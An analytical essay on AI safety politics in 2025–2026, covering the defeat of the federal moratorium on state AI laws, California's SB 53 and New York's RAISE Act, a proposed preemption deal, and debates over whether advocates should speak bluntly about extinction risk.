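Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics and takes the technology's dangers seriously, thought safety advocates' whole method of persuasion had stopped working. He was writing after the Paris summit of February 2025, where Vice President Vance had rejected safety as the theme. Leicht argued that in 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI and were grateful to anyone who could explain it, and that safety advocates gave them sound information together with a warning. His best example is Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, whose meetings with advocates led to the UK's AI Safety Institute and the first international safety summit.

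By 2025 politicians thought they understood the subject, and an aide could find out in one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Advocates also lacked other leverage. Voters told pollsters they supported safety rules but did not rank them among their priorities. Republicans associated the rules with Biden, and Democrats did not campaign on them. That left what Leicht called "Secret Congress", in which both parties pass a bill because few people notice it. This works only for proposals that carry little political risk, and he thought the advocates' proposals carried too much.

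He was therefore sceptical of quick wins in the states. He advised against preparing for another fight like the one over SB 1047, because opponents would use every unpopular state law against the safety movement.

Within ten months California and New York had both enacted frontier laws. The route Leicht thought closed was open in Albany, where the Senate passed the RAISE Act 58–1 without a debate. Legislators also still listened to experts in 2025. Newsom's panel reported growing evidence of danger, and Wiener built his bill on the report. But it probably helped that the panel's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a well-known critic of SB 1047, so this case partly supports Leicht. He was also right that winning in a state would attract enemies, as Alex Bores found when Leading the Future chose him as its first target.

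### Who defeated the moratorium

After the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, many organisations described their part in the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation had helped organise more than 130 groups and 260 state legislators. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, had led a coalition of more than 140 groups and said its campaigns had prompted over 100,000 people to contact Congress. Issue One, which works on political reform, counted 60,000 grassroots advocates. These totals probably overlap, and each group had an incentive to emphasise its role to donors. Weeks of this pressure had not stopped Marsha Blackburn from accepting Ted Cruz's compromise, which came close to saving the moratorium.

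Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes the last two days in more detail. Citing Politico, it reports that Blackburn accepted the compromise partly because she thought it would improve the chances of her Kids Online Safety Act. That Sunday night, LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis showing that the text might not protect the state laws she cared about. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly phoned her office to change her mind. She withdrew from the compromise that night.

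Given the order of events, the legal analysis is a more likely cause than the petitions, though the calls from Trump's allies may have mattered as much. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns on child safety, similarly objected in *Victory Dangerous A.I. Moratorium Struck Down* that the amendment defined AI systems so broadly that companies could have challenged almost any child-safety law, including age-verification rules.

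Before the compromise, Senator Blackburn gave the majority leader a letter asking him to remove the moratorium, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. She supported only the weaker compromise version, for about a day. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* incorrectly describes her as having initially supported the moratorium.

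Transformer also admitted an error. When the compromise was announced, it wrote that the AI safety world kept losing every major policy fight, but AI safety advocates won one within 24 hours. Transformer still saw the result as more a victory for groups hostile to technology companies than for AI safety, and bet that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed. Blackburn's conduct supports this view, because she accepted a compromise with no exception for laws on catastrophic risk. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that she was "focusing on the wrong threats", but he agreed with her that Congress should not stop the states while doing nothing itself.

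Supporters of the moratorium drew fewer lessons in public. Doug Kelly of the Meta-backed American Edge Project said that China would benefit, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Transformer quotes Adam Thierer, a long-standing critic of technology regulation, warning that a populist movement now threatened the industry and the administration's plans for it. In June Cruz offered the states grant money but no meaningful federal standard to replace their laws, and Republican leaders tried again in November without one. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that opening without a meaningful standard united their opponents a second time.

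### A common enemy and a proposed trade

In the autumn of 2025 Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* explained why such a victory would be hard to repeat. Unions and child-safety groups could easily agree to oppose a ten-year moratorium, because it would have blocked every group's favourite law, but they had much less reason to support any one proposal on frontier AI. Revanur, who has spent years building these coalitions, agrees that people with different goals are far easier to rally against something than for it.

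California state senator Josh Becker was the only Democrat in his chamber to vote against SB 1047 in August 2024. The following July he said Congress had come "to its senses" in rejecting the moratorium, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). He had written an AI disclosure law that the moratorium threatened.

Leicht went further and wrote that a group concerned mainly with jobs had no good reason to endorse a frontier bill when it could have one about jobs, but the actors' union endorsed SB 1047 and New York parents signed a letter for the RAISE Act. His narrower prediction, that allies would not fight to keep a frontier clause once it endangered a bill, holds up better. In both states, the audit requirement was dropped during negotiations while the rest of the bill went forward.

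Leicht concluded that safety advocates should make a deal with the industry's supporters before angrier groups pushed both aside. Under the deal, Congress would override a fairly broad set of state AI laws in exchange for strong but narrow federal duties on frontier developers. Ball had proposed something similar, with SB 53 as the federal standard. Leicht thought this was too little and wanted at least light testing before release or some regulation of the companies themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation also rejected SB 53 as the federal standard in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), quoting Newsom's experts that "Transparency alone is insufficient". The group had an interest in refusing a deal, since one would have split the coalition it had helped to build.

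Nobody made the deal before the 2026 midterms. Leicht expected the chances of a deal to shrink after the election, but so far they have not clearly shrunk. Lori Trahan's proposal, published two weeks after the election, would impose more duties on frontier developers than her earlier bill, but it is only an outline.

Leicht also feared that Leading the Future would phone congressional offices, mention its money and read out a list of safety groups to avoid. Revanur was not worried, arguing that the super PAC was copying a cryptocurrency campaign that had worked because few voters care about cryptocurrency. She called the strategy "not AGI-pilled", meaning that its funders had not accepted how important AI would become in politics. She was speaking in late May 2026, before Bores lost his primary on 23 June. His defeat does not show which of them was right, because safety groups outspent Leading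 the Future in that race. Leicht had allowed that safety money could help in individual contests, but he doubted that it could protect every legislator the super PAC might threaten, and the result in one district cannot test that doubt.

### Whether the warnings cause a race

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst who sees no reason to expect AGI soon, says he thinks the advocates' main mistake predates these bills. He argues that people who say AI could become all-powerful persuade their listeners to build it. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, met its founder at an event held by the institute now called MIRI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later helped found OpenAI. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked leading figures in the movement whether their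 warnings might speed up the research, and they told him this was entirely plausible.

He expects the same result with governments. If advocates convince Washington that AI will determine the future, he thinks the government will organise the research itself, probably through the military.

Some of the federal record fits this argument. Schumer's roadmap called for heavy research spending, and the Pentagon now has a committee to prepare for AGI. According to Transformer's coverage that week, the budget bill from which the Senate removed the moratorium also included money for the Department of Energy to begin work on "self-improving artificial intelligence models". The clearest case outside the United States is von der Leyen, who used her 2026 forecast to ask for a more flexible budget. But competition with China would explain most of the American examples without any warnings about extinction,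 and the research has stayed in private companies. The European Union, California and New York also passed rules that put no public money into developing more capable models, apart from California's plans for a public computing cluster. His argument is strongest against advocates who assume that politicians who believe them will want to slow down.

### A broader movement or plainer warnings

By the spring of 2026 some advocates wanted to stop opening their arguments with extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes their case, citing a Seismic Foundation poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wants the movement to ally itself with people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, who he thinks face the same unaccountable companies. John Sherman,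 who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". In the same article, Leicht replies that a movement that campaigns on everything will drop extinction from its demands.

The article claims that relying on a few well-connected experts is "not working". That claim was already too strong, because SB 53 was in force and Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, and neither law needed a mass movement. The broad coalition's great success, in July 2025, was blocking a proposal. No legal duty on frontier developers that came out of these fights can be traced to street protest, and a march on Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people.

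Others drew the opposite lesson, that advocates had been too timid. Caution had not protected SB 1047, which opponents attacked as a bill about extinction although its text never mentioned AGI. They argue that if legislators will hear the alarming version anyway, advocates may as well present it themselves and explain it properly. MIRI, which had long treated public persuasion as a distraction, has moved toward this approach. Its president, Nate Soares, toured with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in February 2026 he and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, met Senator Bernie Sanders.

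The best evidence for speaking plainly about extinction risk is that ControlAI got 125 British politicians to sign a statement about it. In the United States, Marjorie Taylor Greene repeated the warning in her own words while opposing the moratorium. Neither led to a frontier AI law. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which mentioned human-level AI in its opening clause, never got a committee vote, but neither did any other federal proposal for compulsory licences or testing. By contrast, SB 53 passed and names loss of control more directly than SB 1047 did, but it also had a new lead sponsor, and its supporters campaigned mostly on transparency.

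Blunt language also has risks for the people who use it. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a petrol-bomb attack on Sam Altman's house. The suspect had reportedly posted in the public chat of the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

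Some opponents had expected the subject to fade. Three weeks after the veto, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies* (2024) that a more measured discussion was replacing the "once-dominant narrative" of existential risk. He also urged the industry to educate policymakers instead of lobbying reactively. Neither happened. The staff analysis of SB 53 included the claim that AGI might not be far away, and the best-known industry effort of 2025 was a super PAC.

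Revanur's account of how she came to worry about advanced AI should trouble both camps. She began as a criminal justice campaigner who thought AI was not good enough to be trusted. Friends tried to reason with her about more powerful systems but failed to persuade her. "Honestly, it wasn't a specific argument that changed my mind," she said. ChatGPT came out in her first year at university, and using it every day changed her mind. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Nathan Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, similarly said he had dismissed most claims about AI as hype until he used it.
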